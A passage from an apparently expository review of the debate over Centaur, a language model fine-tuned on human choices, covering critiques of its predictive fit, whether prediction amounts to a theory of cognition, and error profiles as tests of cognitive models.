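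### Whether training on human choices cancels the evidence

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that Centaur's close fit is unsurprising, because its training rewarded only agreement with human choices. To show that the fit isn't unique to Centaur either, they had five language models that had not been fine-tuned on the experiments each make 300 choices in the treasure hunt. The typical probability of the human choice was about 58% for the best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, and 56% for the worst, compared with 60% for Centaur and 54% for the cognitive model. The difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Centaur was not statistically significant.

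However, Da Pelo and colleagues gave these models a file that no participant had, which listed where each ship would fly and which aliens would hand over treasure on every trial. A model that can look up where the treasure is will often choose as people do, because people have partly learned where it tends to be. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards from the file, two of the models fell to between 50% and 51%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The researchers also estimated the probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from Centaur, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

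The experiment shows that a process people could not have used can fit their responses almost as well as Centaur does, since nobody in the original experiment could look up the answers. It doesn't show that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur under the same conditions.

Centaur's defenders can reply that every cognitive model is adjusted to human data. Da Pelo and colleagues' baseline model, for example, has five parameters that researchers estimate from people's choices, and nobody thinks this disqualifies it. But each of those parameters has a meaning, such as how fast a person learns or how much they plan ahead, and together they allow only a limited range of behaviour. Centaur's fine-tuning adjusted about 105 million parameters, ten for every choice in the data, and none of them has a known meaning.

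Centaur's success with new people and new tasks partly answers the worry about flexibility, because a model that had merely memorized its training data would have failed there. The three slot machines are a stronger test than new people in familiar experiments, who share all the habits of the people in the training data, although that data also included closely related tasks. Because Centaur was fine-tuned on human choices, its resemblance to people on tasks like those it learned from is unsurprising and no longer counts as evidence, but its success on unfamiliar tasks still shows that human behaviour has regularities that carry over from task to task.

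Orr and colleagues suspect that much smaller models could capture these regularities. Binz and colleagues tried an 8-billion-parameter version, which did nearly as well close to the training data but was less reliable on new experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) extends the comparison to models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same choices.

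### What an explanation has to provide

Many critics think that better predictions would not show that a model explains human reasoning. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) write in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even if Centaur behaved like a person under every manipulation, it would be unclear what we had learned. Gary Lupyan, whose study with Studdiford found the close match on everyday problems, told the New York Times that the goal is understanding, not prediction.

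Orr and colleagues say that understanding behaviour requires a theory that names the mechanisms producing it, in terms such as memory, attention and learning, and describes how they work together. Researchers can use such a theory to predict what will happen if they interfere with one part, and to come up with experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought of. They add that a simplified theory can explain something even when its predictions are only approximate. In their view, Centaur leads to a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

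They point to programs such as ACT-R and Soar, which simulate many tasks with one fixed set of memory and decision mechanisms. Allen Newell, who called for such unified theories, proposed twelve criteria for judging them, including learning from the environment and working in real time. According to the Centaur paper, Centaur is the first model to meet most of these criteria. Orr and colleagues count only three that it clearly meets: using a lot of knowledge, coping with the unexpected (though they are not fully convinced of this one) and using language. It does not clearly meet the criteria for learning and real-time operation, because it stops learning once its training ends and has no internal clock that could be compared with human thinking time.

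A theory with explicit mechanisms must also predict what people do. The cognitive model that Binz and colleagues tested on three slot machines has a mechanism for everything it does, but it assigned a typical probability of only 38% to the choices people made, compared with 33% for guessing. A theory that explains choices between two machines but can hardly predict choices among three has probably misidentified something. Orr and colleagues reasonably object that the comparison left out ACT-R and Soar. Running them on the same transcripts would show whether a theory with explicit mechanisms can compete across such a wide range of tasks.

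Centaur has a mechanism, but nobody has described it yet. Its parameters are public, so researchers can look for the mechanism by altering parts of the model, as Studdiford and Lupyan did when they traced a model's human-like errors to attention heads that respond to irrelevant content. A mechanism found this way would explain the model, but it would explain people only if it also correctly predicted something new about them.

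The two sides are closer on this than their titles suggest. Marcel Binz agreed in the New York Times that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", and said he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new ones. The published article ends by leaving the work of turning the model into a theory to future research. According to Orr and colleagues, the earlier preprint went further and claimed that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition. The two sides still disagree about whether a model like Centaur is a step towards such a theory or a useful instrument that does not lead to one.

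### Screening models and finding hypotheses

An intermediate view is that a model of human reasoning should make similar errors to people, but that this is not sufficient. Da Pelo and colleagues build this into a scoring system. They give half the weight to whether a model contains the mechanisms that theories of the task describe, a quarter to how many kinds of ability it covers, and a quarter to how well its performance matches people's. Human-like errors are one part of that last quarter. Centaur gets full marks for them in the treasure hunt because it reproduces the human mixture of better and worse strategies, but its total score is only 0.42 out of 1. Without the matching errors, it would be about 0.29.

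The weights are a matter of judgment. The score for mechanisms assumes that current theories of the task are correct, so a model that worked as people do would score badly if those theories were wrong. Da Pelo and colleagues also gave Centaur no credit for planning because it has no explicit planning component, but they did not examine its internal activity. The scoring system is more useful as a reminder of how many kinds of evidence are relevant than as a measurement.

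Error profiles are useful for ruling out models because they can expose a failure that an average fit hides. For example, people's accuracy at recalling digits drops steeply once a list is longer than about seven, whereas a model that can recall 256 would show no such drop. Comparing accuracy across list lengths would therefore rule out Centaur as a model of human short-term memory, although it predicts people well in the memory experiments it was trained on. Even if Centaur used a human strategy, it couldn't explain errors caused by a memory limit it doesn't have.

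A model that passes the filter can suggest what to test next. In the product experiment, Centaur's successes revealed a pattern that the existing formulas had missed. Testing the candidate explanations for that pattern requires new participants and cases where the explanations predict different results. For instance, researchers could show people many pairs of products in which the best expert disagrees with two or three weaker ones, and vary how reliable the best expert is. The strict counting rule predicts that this reliability matters only in a tie, while the averaged rule predicts that more people will side with the best expert as reliability rises.

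Researchers could also check whether an explanation holds for individuals. If the same mechanism produces errors in two tasks, people who show the error strongly in one should tend to show it in the other. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) takes a step toward this test by training a model to predict individual people's decisions across tasks. Successful predictions would not identify the mechanism, but they would rule out explanations that treat the errors in each task as unrelated.
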